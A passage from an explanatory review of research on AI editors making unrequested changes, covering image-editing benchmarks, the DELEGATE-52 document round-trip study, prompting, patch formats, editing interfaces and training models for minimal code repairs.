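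Google's Nano Banana Pro did much better on simple pictures. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) set puzzles that an editor answers by drawing on the image, such as marking the point where two lines cross. Nano Banana Pro produced the right target in 53.0% of cases and also left the rest of the image intact in 48.7% of all cases, so about one in twelve of its correct answers changed something else. InstructPix2Pix got the target right 322 times but preserved the rest of the image in only one of those. Preservation has improved since 2022, though a photograph has far more detail to preserve than a diagram.

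In *MIEScore* (2026), people rated 12 image editors on tasks that combine material from several pictures. GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Wan2.7-Image most consistently preserved important attributes of the sources, for instance by keeping a person recognizable in the new scene. Ratings of this kind of preservation are only weak evidence of whether the background stayed fixed.

Newer editors are already in use, including GPT-Image-2.5 Flare and Nano Banana 2, both of which *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) tested. The pixel measurements above are good evidence that over-editing was common among recent models, but not of how well the best current model avoids it.

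### Several edits in a row

People often edit a picture several times, and I2EBench 2.0 tests this with sequences of two to five instructions. An editor passes only if every round succeeds. Success rates fell sharply, and Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the editors handle successive edits poorly.

Some decline is unavoidable, because more rounds give an editor more chances to fail. The third column below estimates how often Qwen-Image would pass if each round were as hard as a single edit and sequences of two, three, four and five rounds were equally common:

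| Request | Single edit | Expected over a sequence | Observed over a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 88% | 65% | 64% |
| Remove an object | 78% | 44% | 43% |
| Change a colour | 83% | 54% | 67% |
| Place something in a given direction | 83% | 53% | 57% |
| Change the background | 96% | 88% | 82% |
| Change the number of objects | 65% | 25% | 12% |

For replacing and removing objects, the observed rates nearly match the expected ones, so the decline doesn't show that the picture had deteriorated. Results for counting were worse than expected, possibly because an object lost in an early round also makes later counts wrong.

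These tests don't measure preservation. Ma and colleagues left out region accuracy because each editor produces a different picture after the first round, so every editor would need newly drawn masks. They did apply an automatic attractiveness score to eight older editors. When the task was removing objects, the score dropped over a sequence of edits for seven of the eight. That fits a gradual loss of quality, but the score doesn't compare the result with the original.

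Testers can miss drift if they compare each picture only with the one before. Suppose every edit brightens the designer's picture by 0.015. Each step stays below the threshold of 0.02, so the unchanged ratio is 100% every time. After five edits the picture is 0.075 brighter than the original, and the unchanged ratio between the first and last pictures is zero. *MTEdit* (2026) therefore has its judge score the current picture against the first one, from 0 to 10. A picture gets 10 if only the authorised changes are visible, and 3 if it has lost or replaced many elements it should have kept.

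The editor could limit drift by keeping the original picture and restoring from it everything the designer hasn't asked to change. Rerunning all the instructions on the original would also keep drift from building up, but the model might draw the red door differently the second time. The designer would then lose an edit she had already accepted, which is the persistence problem again.

### Changes that ought to spread

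Suppose the designer asks the model to remove the gull, which is reflected in the water. The gull covers 38 pixels and its reflection 19. Removing the reflection is an entailed change, since a reflection with no gull above it would look like a mistake. But if the mask covers only the gull, a correct edit changes 19 of the 962 pixels outside the mask and has an unchanged ratio of 98%, while a faulty edit that leaves the reflection in place scores 100%.

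A strict mask can also cause the mistake. The method of He and colleagues keeps only the largest connected region, so it would probably restore a reflection that doesn't touch the gull. Shadows raise the same problem because they can fall far from the objects that cast them.

Testers could divide the picture into areas that must change, may change and must stay the same. They would measure preservation only in the areas that must stay the same, and ask a judge whether the reflection is correct. Someone has to draw the areas, though, and it is not always clear how far an effect should reach. For example, removing a lamp from a dark room may change the lighting on every wall.

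When an edit changes the weather, there may be no area to protect. Zang and colleagues class weather, lighting and season as changes to the whole image. If the designer asks for snow, it should settle on the rocks and the roof, and the light should become greyer. Using a mask to limit the edit to the sky would leave a summer landscape beneath falling snow. The pixel measures are of no use here, because every pixel is allowed to change.

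Some properties of the picture should still stay the same, such as the shape of the lighthouse, the number of windows and the position of the camera. A tester could check them with questions like those in I2EBench 2.0, such as how many windows the lighthouse has before and after the snow is added. Someone would have to choose the questions in advance and include properties that the request didn't mention, so the test could still miss that a gull had disappeared.

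Sometimes only the user can say how far a change should spread. A real sunset would turn a lighthouse's white walls orange, but a user who asks for a sunset may want the walls to stay white to match her website. An editor could show her both versions, as Cascaval and colleagues' CAD system did when a drag had several possible meanings.

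## Testing a long series of edits to one document

Unrequested changes can build up in a repeatedly edited document, as they do in a picture, and someone who no longer rereads the whole text may not notice them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models for this. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has a model make 20 successive changes to a document, with nobody correcting it between edits.

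### Asking for a change and then its reverse

Testing a long series of edits would normally require someone to write out the correct result of each one. Laban and colleagues avoid this by choosing edits that have an exact reverse. One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation:

1. The model receives the ledger and splits it into separate files, one for each category of expense.
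2. In a fresh session, with no record of the first request, the model receives those files and merges them into one ledger in order of date.
3. Software compares the merged ledger with the original.

If the model makes no mistakes, the two ledgers match. In symbols, one round trip and its score are

$$\hat{s} = M\big(M(s,\ x^{\rightarrow}),\ x^{\leftarrow}\big) \qquad\qquad \text{score} = \mathrm{sim}(s,\ \hat{s})$$

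Here *s* is the original document, *M* is the model, and the two *x*'s are the edit request and the request that reverses it. The function "sim" gives 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no match. The next round trip starts from *ŝ*, so any damage carries over, but the software always compares the result with the original ledger. Ten round trips make up the 20 interactions.

Other tasks for the ledger include converting the amounts to euros and rewriting it in another accounting format. Some edits, such as reordering the sections of a report, would normally destroy information, so the request also includes an instruction to save the old order in a separate file.

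The benchmark has 310 work environments from 52 professional domains, including crystallography, film subtitles and recipes. Each environment has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and an average of about seven editing tasks. Each also has 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which cover related topics but aren't needed for the tasks. In the Hack Club environment, for example, the distractors include the organization's expense reimbursement policy.

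Comparing the documents word by word would penalise harmless differences, so Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each domain, called a parser, that breaks a document into its meaningful parts. The recipe parser extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. They checked each scoring program by deleting parts of documents. For example, removing a fifth of the parts had to lower the score by at least a fifth.

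They also tried GPT-5.4 as a judge. When the two documents were of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores. This comparison assumes the parsers are correct, but they at least apply the same rule every time.

### What was left after 20 interactions

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. These are points on the similarity scale, so a loss of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words disappeared. The table shows some of the results, and its fourth column shows what each model would have scored if it had lost the same share in every round trip as in its first.

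| Model | After 1 round trip | After 10 round trips | Expected after 10 at a constant rate | Runs with at least one drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 0% | 96% |

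Python was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models kept at least 98% of their Python files, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) gives the average loss in Python as less than 1%.

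The second request tells the model to restore what was there before, which may be why Python files fared better here than in Zhu and colleagues' repair tests.

Stronger models also damaged documents differently. In the 38 domains where counting parts made sense, missing content accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. Most of the Claude models' loss came from content that was still there but wrong. Such errors are harder to catch, because a ledger with a few altered amounts still looks normal, unlike one missing half its entries.

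### Whether errors compound steadily

If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept 96.8% of what remained on every round trip, it would have had 0.968¹⁰ ≈ 72% left after ten. It kept 80.9%, and the other models in the table also did better than a constant rate predicts. So on average, early errors did not cause damage to accelerate, but this doesn't show that the models became more careful or repaired their mistakes.

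Differences between documents could produce the same slowdown. Suppose a quarter of the documents lost 12.8% of their remaining score on every round trip and the others lost nothing. The average score would be 96.8% after the first round trip and 81% after the tenth. That is almost exactly Gemini's result, even though no document's rate of loss changed.

The losses were very uneven. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least ten points in one round trip a critical failure, and such failures account for 86% of Gemini's total loss. They occurred in 38% of its runs and lowered those runs' scores by about 50 points on average. The average curve is smooth, but many documents stayed nearly intact while the model badly damaged some others. Someone who checked the first few edits and found no errors could easily miss the later edit that caused the damage.

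Gemini lost only 1.3 points over its last three round trips, but would have lost about 7 at a constant rate. Repeated tasks probably contributed to this slowdown too, since an environment has about seven tasks on average and many runs had begun to repeat them by the eighth round trip.

A separate test supports this explanation. When GPT-5.4 repeated a single task and its reverse ten times, it finished at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the tasks varied, although the two scores were almost equal after the first round trip. Laban and colleagues therefore expect that ten different tasks per document would have caused larger losses. Repetition didn't stop the damage completely, though. In a run of 50 round trips, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9% after the tenth to 58.7% after the last.

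None of these figures shows which step caused an error. The software scores only the completed round trip, so a transaction missing from the merged ledger could have disappeared during the split or the merge. The score also doesn't show whether the model damaged something it was working on or something it only had to copy.

A short test is also a poor substitute for a long one. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after one round trip, but almost 16 points apart after ten.

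### Longer documents, extra files and editing tools

To test the effect of length, Laban and colleagues cut documents from five domains to six sizes and gave them to GPT-5.4 without distractors. After ten round trips, the model had preserved 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% in those of about 10,000. Each additional 1,000 tokens reduced the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. Ten round trips offer ten times as many chances to make an error as one, so steady accumulation would produce more than this fivefold increase. The result is therefore no evidence that the damage accelerates, although the researchers say that the effect "snowballs".

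Removing the distractor files raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip, but by 6.3 points, to 77.8%, after ten. Three other GPT models gained between 2.8 and 8.4 points after ten. People who attach a whole folder to a request may therefore get a worse edit than if they attached only the file they wanted changed.

In these tests the model had to write out every changed file in full, and editing tools should reduce that copying. Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic set of tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python code. All four did worse:

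| Model | 1 round trip, no tools | 1 round trip, tools | 10 round trips, no tools | 10 round trips, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 89.2% | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 83.2% | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 84.4% | 49.5% | 40.4% |

For the three newer models, most or all of the gap was there after the first round trip, so the tools did not make later edits much more damaging.

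The researchers suggest two reasons why tools didn't help. Models using tools had to read two to five times as much text, and models tend to do worse with longer inputs. The tasks also required judgement about the content, so a short program could rarely do the whole job. GPT-4.1 used code for 10% of its edits, and even GPT-5.4 used it for only 45%, slightly less often than it wrote out files directly.

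The software developer Simon Willison objected to this test in a Hacker News discussion of *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He argued that reading a whole file and writing it back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". This fairly describes much of what the models did, and they had no dedicated command for replacing a single passage. But they could have made such replacements with Python, so the result also reflects how they used the tools they had. Microsoft Research agrees that the set-up doesn't represent products built for a particular kind of work. It says such products can reduce the damage by checking results and using specialised tools, but gives no measurements.

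### Failed edits and damaged content

A low score on DELEGATE-52 can mean that a model damaged content it should have left alone or that it failed at a difficult task. Laban and colleagues chose edits that transform much of the document, because a model could reverse a simple addition by deleting it. For example, converting a ledger to euros requires changing every amount. If the model is then asked to convert the amounts back and misses some, it has left part of the requested edit undone rather than changed something outside the request.

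The benchmark therefore measures something broader than edit fidelity in a local edit. If a model were asked to move the payment date in the designer's contract and then move it back, nearly all of the text would be outside the requests. The scores don't show how well a model would do after ten such edits. A test of this could use the same parsers to compare only the parts that the model was never asked to change.

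Scores can also be too high, because a model that ignored both requests and returned the ledger unchanged would get 100%. To see whether this happened, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps from runs with high and low scores. It found that the models attempted all or part of the task in 93.8% of steps. Even among round trips that scored below 20%, the figure was 82.3%, which is good evidence that low scores came from real attempts. However, the models attempted only part of the task in 16.7% of steps, and a partial edit is probably easier to undo.

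The researchers also argue that a second error is very unlikely to cancel the first one exactly. That is reasonable for a wrong amount, but some errors disappear without a second error. If the model puts a hotel bill in the file for meals without changing the entry itself, merging the files by date puts the bill back where it was. The ledger then gets a perfect score even though the split was wrong. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a good score doesn't guarantee a good first edit, and say it should be read as a measure of how well content survives a cycle of edits.

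They also defend using fresh sessions, arguing that people often hand over work on different days or to different colleagues. But most people would look at the document at some point during 20 edits. Microsoft Research calls the benchmark a stress test and says it doesn't measure whether tasks succeed or users are satisfied.

### Better tools and newer models

The closest evidence on better tools comes from *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 210 tasks involving spreadsheets, Word documents, slides and PDFs. Software checks that each finished file contains the requested changes and that specified other content stayed the same. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks with a fixed set of document commands, 52.4% with a command line and 64.8% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Adding written guidance on each file format raised the Codex figure to 67.1%.

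The choice of tools can clearly matter a lot, which supports Willison's objection. But Jiang and colleagues did not test models without tools, and a higher pass rate may mostly mean the model completed more requests. They found many cases of what they call destructive editing, where an agent makes the visible change but breaks the file's structure. In one case, an agent made a PowerPoint table look right without properly updating the underlying table. More often, a file failed because it looked plausible but didn't meet the task's requirements, for example when a spreadsheet had a fixed number where it needed a formula.

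A dedicated editing tool may matter less than a command line. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 passed 35 or 36 of 45 hard tasks in the standard version of Claude Code. Without the file-editing tools, it could still edit through the command line, and its results stayed within one task of that range. These pass rates don't measure side effects.

Since a few large failures cause most of the loss in DELEGATE-52, saving progress between steps might also help. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026) compared ways of converting legislation into XML, a structured text format. Results varied most when a single agent kept all its work in one long context. Only a system that stored its state between steps and passed it from one agent to the next eliminated the very low scores. However, the paper tested conversion rather than editing, and a saved state protects a document from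 later damage only if a person or program detects it.

*PatchWrite* (2026) tested small edits to manuscripts, keeping a change only if the document still compiled. Readers compared 16 pairs of drafts in which the facts had to stay the same. Both drafts in each pair fixed the original fault, but readers always preferred the one with a small edit to the one with a rewritten section. The readers judged patches known to be correct, so the test did not measure how often a model writes a correct patch.

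The published DELEGATE-52 scores end with models from early 2026. The final score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o (November 2024) to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026), so later models probably preserve more. Even so, a model that scored 99% after one round trip would score only about 90% after ten if it lost the same share each time. To keep 98% after ten, it could lose no more than 0.2% per round trip.

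## Getting narrower edits without retraining

The easiest way to get a narrower edit is to ask for one. If that isn't enough, a user can generate several answers and keep the best. A developer can also change the format in which the model returns its edits, or the interface people use to request them. None of these methods changes the model, but they take extra computing or reading time or, in some cases, lead to missed corrections.

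### Asking the model to keep the rest

Zhu and colleagues tested code repair with a plain request and with one that added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". With the longer request, the average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and added complexity fell by 27%. The pass rate rose by 2.3 points to 83.7%. It rose in 40 of the 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, but Magistral Medium lost four points.

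The models that over-edited most improved most with the instruction. GPT-5.5's excess nearly halved, from 0.30 to 0.16, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 0.070 to 0.056. Even with the instruction, GPT-5.5 had more than twice the excess that Opus 4.7 had without it, so switching from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7 would have helped more than adding the instruction.

Stricter wording can do more. Zhu and colleagues tried several versions on Qwen3-14B, a small open model:

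| Added instruction | Pass rate | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Change at most three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The pass rates differ by at most nine tasks out of 400, so the differences in edit size are more informative. The three-line limit was safe here because no known repair changed more than two lines. A programmer with an undiagnosed bug can't know what limit to set, so asking for "the smallest possible patch" is the better default.

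Asking models to preserve voice had a weaker effect on personal stories. When van Nuenen asked models to improve a story "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone", the average shift across the 13 style markers fell 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76 standard deviations. Lexical diversity still rose by 35%, compared with 53% under the plain "improve" prompt. The shifts in emotion words and word length shrank by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only 10% to 15%. With GPT-5.4 and Claude, the voice-preserving prompt made contractions slightly more common instead of rarer, and sentences shorter instead of longer.

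Van Nuenen suggests that such prompts may be better at stopping a model from adding things than from removing them. His results only partly support this, because the prompts stopped the models from removing contractions and clauses that describe actions, such as "I walked".

The instruction to preserve everything else helped least in Chang and colleagues' rewriting task, where the model had to bring texts to chosen levels of qualities such as formality and length. They compared eight kinds of prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, including some that made the model propose its edits first and some that gave concrete advice, such as using fewer contractions. Side effects fell slightly under some prompts, including the simple request with the preservation instruction, but stayed high under all eight.

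The preservation instruction also seems to have made the model change too little. Median miscalibration was 0.667 with the standard prompt, which included the instruction, and 0.444 when Chang and colleagues removed it and added concrete advice. Each change tended to help by itself, so the advice doesn't account for all of the improvement. Similarly, in Karpo and Chernodub's grammar correction tests, asking for minimal edits made the models leave more real errors in place.

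### Why the instruction works better on code

Zhu and colleagues attribute their result to framing. A model asked to fix a function behaves as if it should deliver robust code, and the added words indicate that the existing code is worth keeping. This explanation is plausible and fits the rise in pass rates, but they didn't test it separately from the instruction itself.

Another possible reason is that the model can copy more of the text in some tasks than in others. In a one-token repair, it can copy nearly the whole function exactly. Improving a story or making an essay more formal requires new wording in most sentences, and each new word can affect something the writer wanted to keep. What the instructions ask the model to preserve may also matter. The model is given the "original code", but it has to infer an author's voice, and "anything else" could mean almost any property of the text.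 To test either idea, researchers would have to vary the size of the request, or the thing to preserve, within one kind of text.

The evidence counts against two simpler explanations: that the instruction works only on the largest models, and that models can't produce a rewrite with fewer side effects. Chang and colleagues compared prompts on a small model, but in the code tests the instruction also cut the average excess of five open models from 0.176 to 0.121. Chang and colleagues tested the second explanation by sampling many answers to each request.

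### Keeping the best of several answers

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Best-of-*N* sampling generates *N* answers, scores them and keeps the best. Chang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the rewrite with the lowest steering error.

The best of four answers from this small model beat the single answers of every larger model in the study. Its median steering error was 0.404, versus 0.429 for GPT-4.1, and its median orthogonality was 0.673, versus 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B. The model could therefore write better versions than it usually did.

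Further improvement took much more computing. Each doubling of the number of answers lowered the median error by at most 0.031. Going from 4 answers to 128 takes five doublings, or 32 times the computing, so the error could have fallen by at most 0.155, to about 0.25.

The slow improvement makes sense if good answers are rare. If a share *p* of a model's answers are good enough, the chance of getting at least one in *N* attempts is

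$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

When one answer in 20 is good enough, four attempts succeed 19% of the time and 32 attempts succeed 81% of the time.

In a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality, the best of 128 answers had an average steering error of 0.210, compared with 0.300 for a single answer. Most of the gain came from moving closer to the requested level. Average orthogonality fell only from 0.147 to 0.121, and it was already low partly because the model had returned 13% of the texts unchanged. When the two attributes had to move in opposite directions, orthogonality didn't improve (0.330 for one answer and 0.341 for the best of 128). Picking the answer with the lowest total error can favour a rewrite that moves further towards the goal even if it also strays further from the requested direction.

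These results are also better than most users could expect, because the software chose answers with the same formulas that defined the goal. Someone who wants a warmer letter has no such formula and would have to read every version herself. Sampling suits code better, since software can discard the patches that fail the tests and keep the smallest one that passes. But that patch may handle only the tested input, so someone still has to read it.

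Software can also compare the answers change by change and keep only the changes that most of them share. Goto and colleagues use this idea in their edit-level voting for grammar correction. It should remove random slips, but it can't remove a habit. If most of the answers replace "But" with "However", the software will keep that change.

### Returning a patch instead of the whole file

A model can avoid errors in copying unchanged text by returning only a patch describing its changes, rather than the whole document. Software then applies the patch to the original and leaves everything else exactly as it was.

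Two formats are common. A unified diff, which is standard in programming tools, gives line numbers and marks each removed line with a minus sign and each added line with a plus sign. A search-and-replace patch gives the exact old text and its replacement, for example "payment by 1 March" and "payment by 15 March".

Models handle line numbers poorly. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), patches located by line number were far less accurate than whole-code answers, even when the input code had numbered lines. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) compared patch formats by giving models a file and a written description of the fix. Llama-405B solved at best 53% of the tasks with search-and-replace, 30% with unified diffs and 26% with a shorter line-based format. The proposed reason is that search-and-replace looks like the ordinary code in a model's training data. *Diff-XYZ*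 (2025) also found search-and-replace the best format overall, especially for larger models, though smaller open models did poorly with every format.

Search-and-replace can fail even when the intended edit is correct. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested this without a model, using software to turn correct edits into patches, apply them, and check the results against the intended documents. Unified diffs succeeded every time but took 17% to 64% more tokens than the paper's own compact format. Search-and-replace failed in 11 of 97 cases, always because the quoted text occurred more than once. In a contract, for example, "1 March" also occurs inside "11 March" and "21 March", so a program that doesn't check for multiple matches could change the wrong date.

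Software can catch this error by rejecting any patch whose search text doesn't occur exactly once, then asking the model to quote more of the surrounding text. A rejected patch requires another attempt, but the user knows about it, whereas nothing warns the user if a word changes while the model copies a whole file.

A patch format also limits which entailed changes a model can make. *SWE-Tester* (2026) rejected formats that can only insert or replace whole functions, because they can't edit an import or a constant at the top of a file. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model for a code-completion product that needs to edit several places at once. The model is built around patches that give a file, a line number and the line to remove. In one example, it finishes renaming a parameter where the programmer is typing, then updates two later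 lines and a call in another file. Line numbers can evidently work in a model built to use them, and the format is more compact than rewriting the code around the cursor.

These comparisons mostly measured whether a patch worked, not whether it was narrow. A model can still write a patch that replaces ten good clauses. In DELEGATE-52, models with file-editing tools often rewrote whole files anyway. A developer who wants small patches has to give the model a command for making them and check their size.

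### Pointing, locking and asking

A better prompt or format still doesn't let users predict what the model will do. The computer scientist Maneesh Agrawala made this his main complaint in a 2023 essay, *Unpredictable Black Boxes are Terrible Interfaces*. People use a tool well when they can predict how their input will affect the result. Agrawala argued that generative models don't allow this, so users fall back on trial and error. Human collaborators are also hard to predict, but they share some of our assumptions and can ask what we meant.

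*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pondoc and colleagues, 2023), which Agrawala also co-wrote, breaks the problem into three gaps. A user may not know whether the model can do the task, how to tell it what to do, or how to judge the result. A writer using a word processor can picture a long heading, see that it will look clumsy and shorten it before typing, but she can't do the same with a prompt because she doesn't know how its words lead to the output. The argument is theoretical, but it fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that more than a third of people asked to reproduce a picture finished no closer to it than they had started.

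*Feedforward in Generative AI* (2025) proposes that interfaces show users what the model will generate before they submit a prompt. For an edit, the interface could simply highlight the passages the model is likely to change. Even without seeing the new wording, the user would know where to look for it.

Selecting a passage can narrow edits further, because software can then confine the change to that passage. DirectGPT, an experimental interface, lets people edit parts of generated text directly instead of prompting repeatedly. According to *Designing Effective LLM-Assisted Interfaces for Curriculum Development* (2025), 12 expert users finished tasks faster and were more satisfied with it than with traditional interfaces.

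*AI-Instruments* (Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues, 2025) turns prompts into on-screen tools for making images. A user can fill a brush with a prompt and paint over the part of an image she wants to change. She can also break an image's description into fragments and alter one of them, but the software then generates a new image, so the rest may change too. Twelve people tried the tools and described their experience, but the study did not measure how much of an image stayed the same after an edit.

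People can also learn what to ask for by using direct controls. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) tested a map editor with direct controls, written prompts or both. Participants who had used the direct controls were more successful when they later had only prompts. Several had studied the buttons and menus to work out what the model could change.

Some properties, such as tone, run through the whole text, so a writer can't select them by pointing to a passage. *DimSteer* (2026) generates several answers to a prompt, finds how they differ, and turns those differences into sliders. If the answers vary in formality, the writer gets a formality slider even if she never mentioned formality. She could use this to spot a likely side effect, but a slider that regenerates the text can still change wording she wants to keep.

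Pointing and locking work best when the user already knows everything that has to change. If the designer locks every clause except the payment clause, the model has to be able to ask to edit any locked clauses that depend on it. It should also ask when there is more than one reasonable way to proceed, but not otherwise, because each question takes her time.

### One request from start to finish

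The designer's contract shows how these methods can work together. The start of interest and the reminder, sent ten days before payment, both depend on the payment date, and the contract expires on 10 March. She selects the payment clause and writes:

> Move the payment date to 15 March and update any date that depends on it. Keep every other word exactly as it is. If anything else conflicts with the new date, tell me and don't change it.

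1. The model lists the clauses it expects to change, without editing them. The software asks for this list four times and combines the answers. A list is only a few words long, so the extra attempts cost little, and a clause missing from one list may appear in another.
2. The model points out that the contract will now expire before payment is due and asks whether to extend it. She tells it to leave the expiry date alone.
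3. The software unlocks the dates in the payment, interest and reminder clauses and locks everything else.
4. The model returns three replacements:

| Clause | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | by 1 March | by 15 March |
| Interest | from 2 March | from 16 March |
| Reminder | on 19 February | on 5 March |

5. The software checks that each old phrase occurs exactly once in its clause, then applies the replacements to a copy of the contract.

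Before she accepts the copy, the software compares it with the original word by word. The edit passes only if the changes are exactly the three she allowed. If the model had also changed "reasonable endeavours" to "best efforts" inside the payment clause, locking the other clauses would not have prevented this, but the software would have found the fourth change and shown it to her.

The software then searches the copy for the old dates, in case a payment schedule on the last page still lists 1 March. This catches entailed changes that the model left off all four lists, as long as the text to be changed contains an old date. It can't catch a clause that sets delivery of the finished designs for two weeks after payment. The clause's wording stays the same, but delivery moves from 15 March to 29 March, which is after the client's website opens on the 20th, and only the designer knows that opening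 date.

For code, the software can make the same comparison and also run tests of the old behaviour. A request to make the whole contract friendlier is harder to check, because almost any word may change. The software could compare the names, amounts, dates and words of obligation in the two versions. That would flag "best efforts" if the phrase is on its list, but it can miss a reversed argument. Claude reversed the argument of the student's essay on self-driving cars by keeping the words "do not outweigh" and swapping what came before and after them.

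## Training models to leave the rest unchanged

Users have to repeat a preservation instruction in every request, and many models over-edit even with one. Training could make narrow edits the default. Developers mainly use three kinds of training, which can all be illustrated with code repair. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a broken function with a good repair and makes each token of that repair more likely. Preference training gives it two repairs of the same function and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own repairs, software scores them with a formula called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring repairs more likely.

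### A reward for small repairs

Zhu and colleagues tried all three on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Their reward for a repair *M* combines the tests with the excess edit distance *E*(*M*), their measure of how much a repair changes beyond the known fix:

$$r(M) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - E(M) & \text{if the repair passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

The table applies this to a 100-token function with one wrong token:

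| Repair | Unnecessary new tokens | Excess edit distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | about 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Passes | about 43 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Passes | about 68 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Fails | any number | any | −0.20 |

A working repair with an excess of 0.30, GPT-5.5's average in the code tests, gets no more reward than a broken one, and a working repair with a higher excess gets less. Training compares each repair's reward with the average for the same program, which is −0.16 if these four repairs are the model's attempts. Training therefore makes the five-token repair more likely and the other three less likely, and it most strongly discourages the working repair with 68 extra tokens.

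Most programmers would rather have a bulky fix than a broken function. The reward ranks them the other way, which does little harm here because every planted bug has a tiny fix. If a bug could be fixed only by rewriting the function, the same reward could teach the model to give up.

### Results on unfamiliar bugs

Zhu and colleagues used a training set of 4,141 programs, each with one to ten planted bugs. They trained one supervised version of the model on the known repairs and another on the three smallest working repairs out of the model's own eight attempts. For preference training, they paired the smallest working repair with the largest. They then tested the model on the same kinds of bug and on 20 other kinds, such as swapping "min" with "max".

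| Training | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, unfamiliar bugs | Excess edit distance, unfamiliar bugs | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, known repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Supervised, own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The general coding score comes from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which the model scored 32.6% before this training. Supervised training on the known repairs seems to have taught the model to undo particular kinds of bug. The model failed on most other kinds and lost almost half of its general coding score. Reinforcement learning kept the edits small on unfamiliar bugs without any such loss.

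Unlike this comparison, a second one with a single bug per program includes the untrained model's repairs. The untrained model passed 74.5% of the time with an excess of 0.089. Reinforcement learning reduced the excess to 0.024, with a pass rate of 75.3%. Preference training reduced the excess further, to 0.013, but lowered the pass rate to 64.0%.

Reinforcement learning had 16 attempts per program to learn from, while the methods that used the model's own repairs had eight. With only eight attempts, reinforcement learning still had an excess of just 0.030 in the main test, so the extra attempts don't explain its advantage.

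Zhu and colleagues also varied the reward. Compared with the full reward, rewarding only correctness raised the excess from 0.050 to 0.189 and lowered the pass rate from 78.2% to 73.5%. Rewarding only small edits did surprisingly well, with a pass rate of 77.5% and an excess of 0.070. They explain that a correct solution in this data is also a small edit, but that can't be the whole explanation, because returning the broken function unchanged is an even smaller edit. Perhaps failed repairs still received the −0.2 in this version.

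Training with a reward that also penalised added complexity led to more complex code than rewarding correctness alone. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the complexity measure is too coarse for such small repairs.

Most of the improvement could be achieved by training an adapter, a relatively small set of extra numbers, while the original model stayed fixed. The largest adapter they tried matched full training, with a pass rate of 79.7% and an excess of 0.051. They conclude that minimal editing is more a preference than a new skill. This fits the first section's argument that models can already make narrow edits but follow a different standard, although a small adapter could also add a narrow skill, such as spotting planted bugs.

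The habit also carried over from planted Python bugs to real Java bugs from the Defects4J collection. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while the pass rate barely changed (7.4% before, 7.0% after). A 14-billion-parameter model improved less, from 0.105 to 0.074, and passed about 15% of the time. Because so few repairs worked, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

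### What happens when only the tests count

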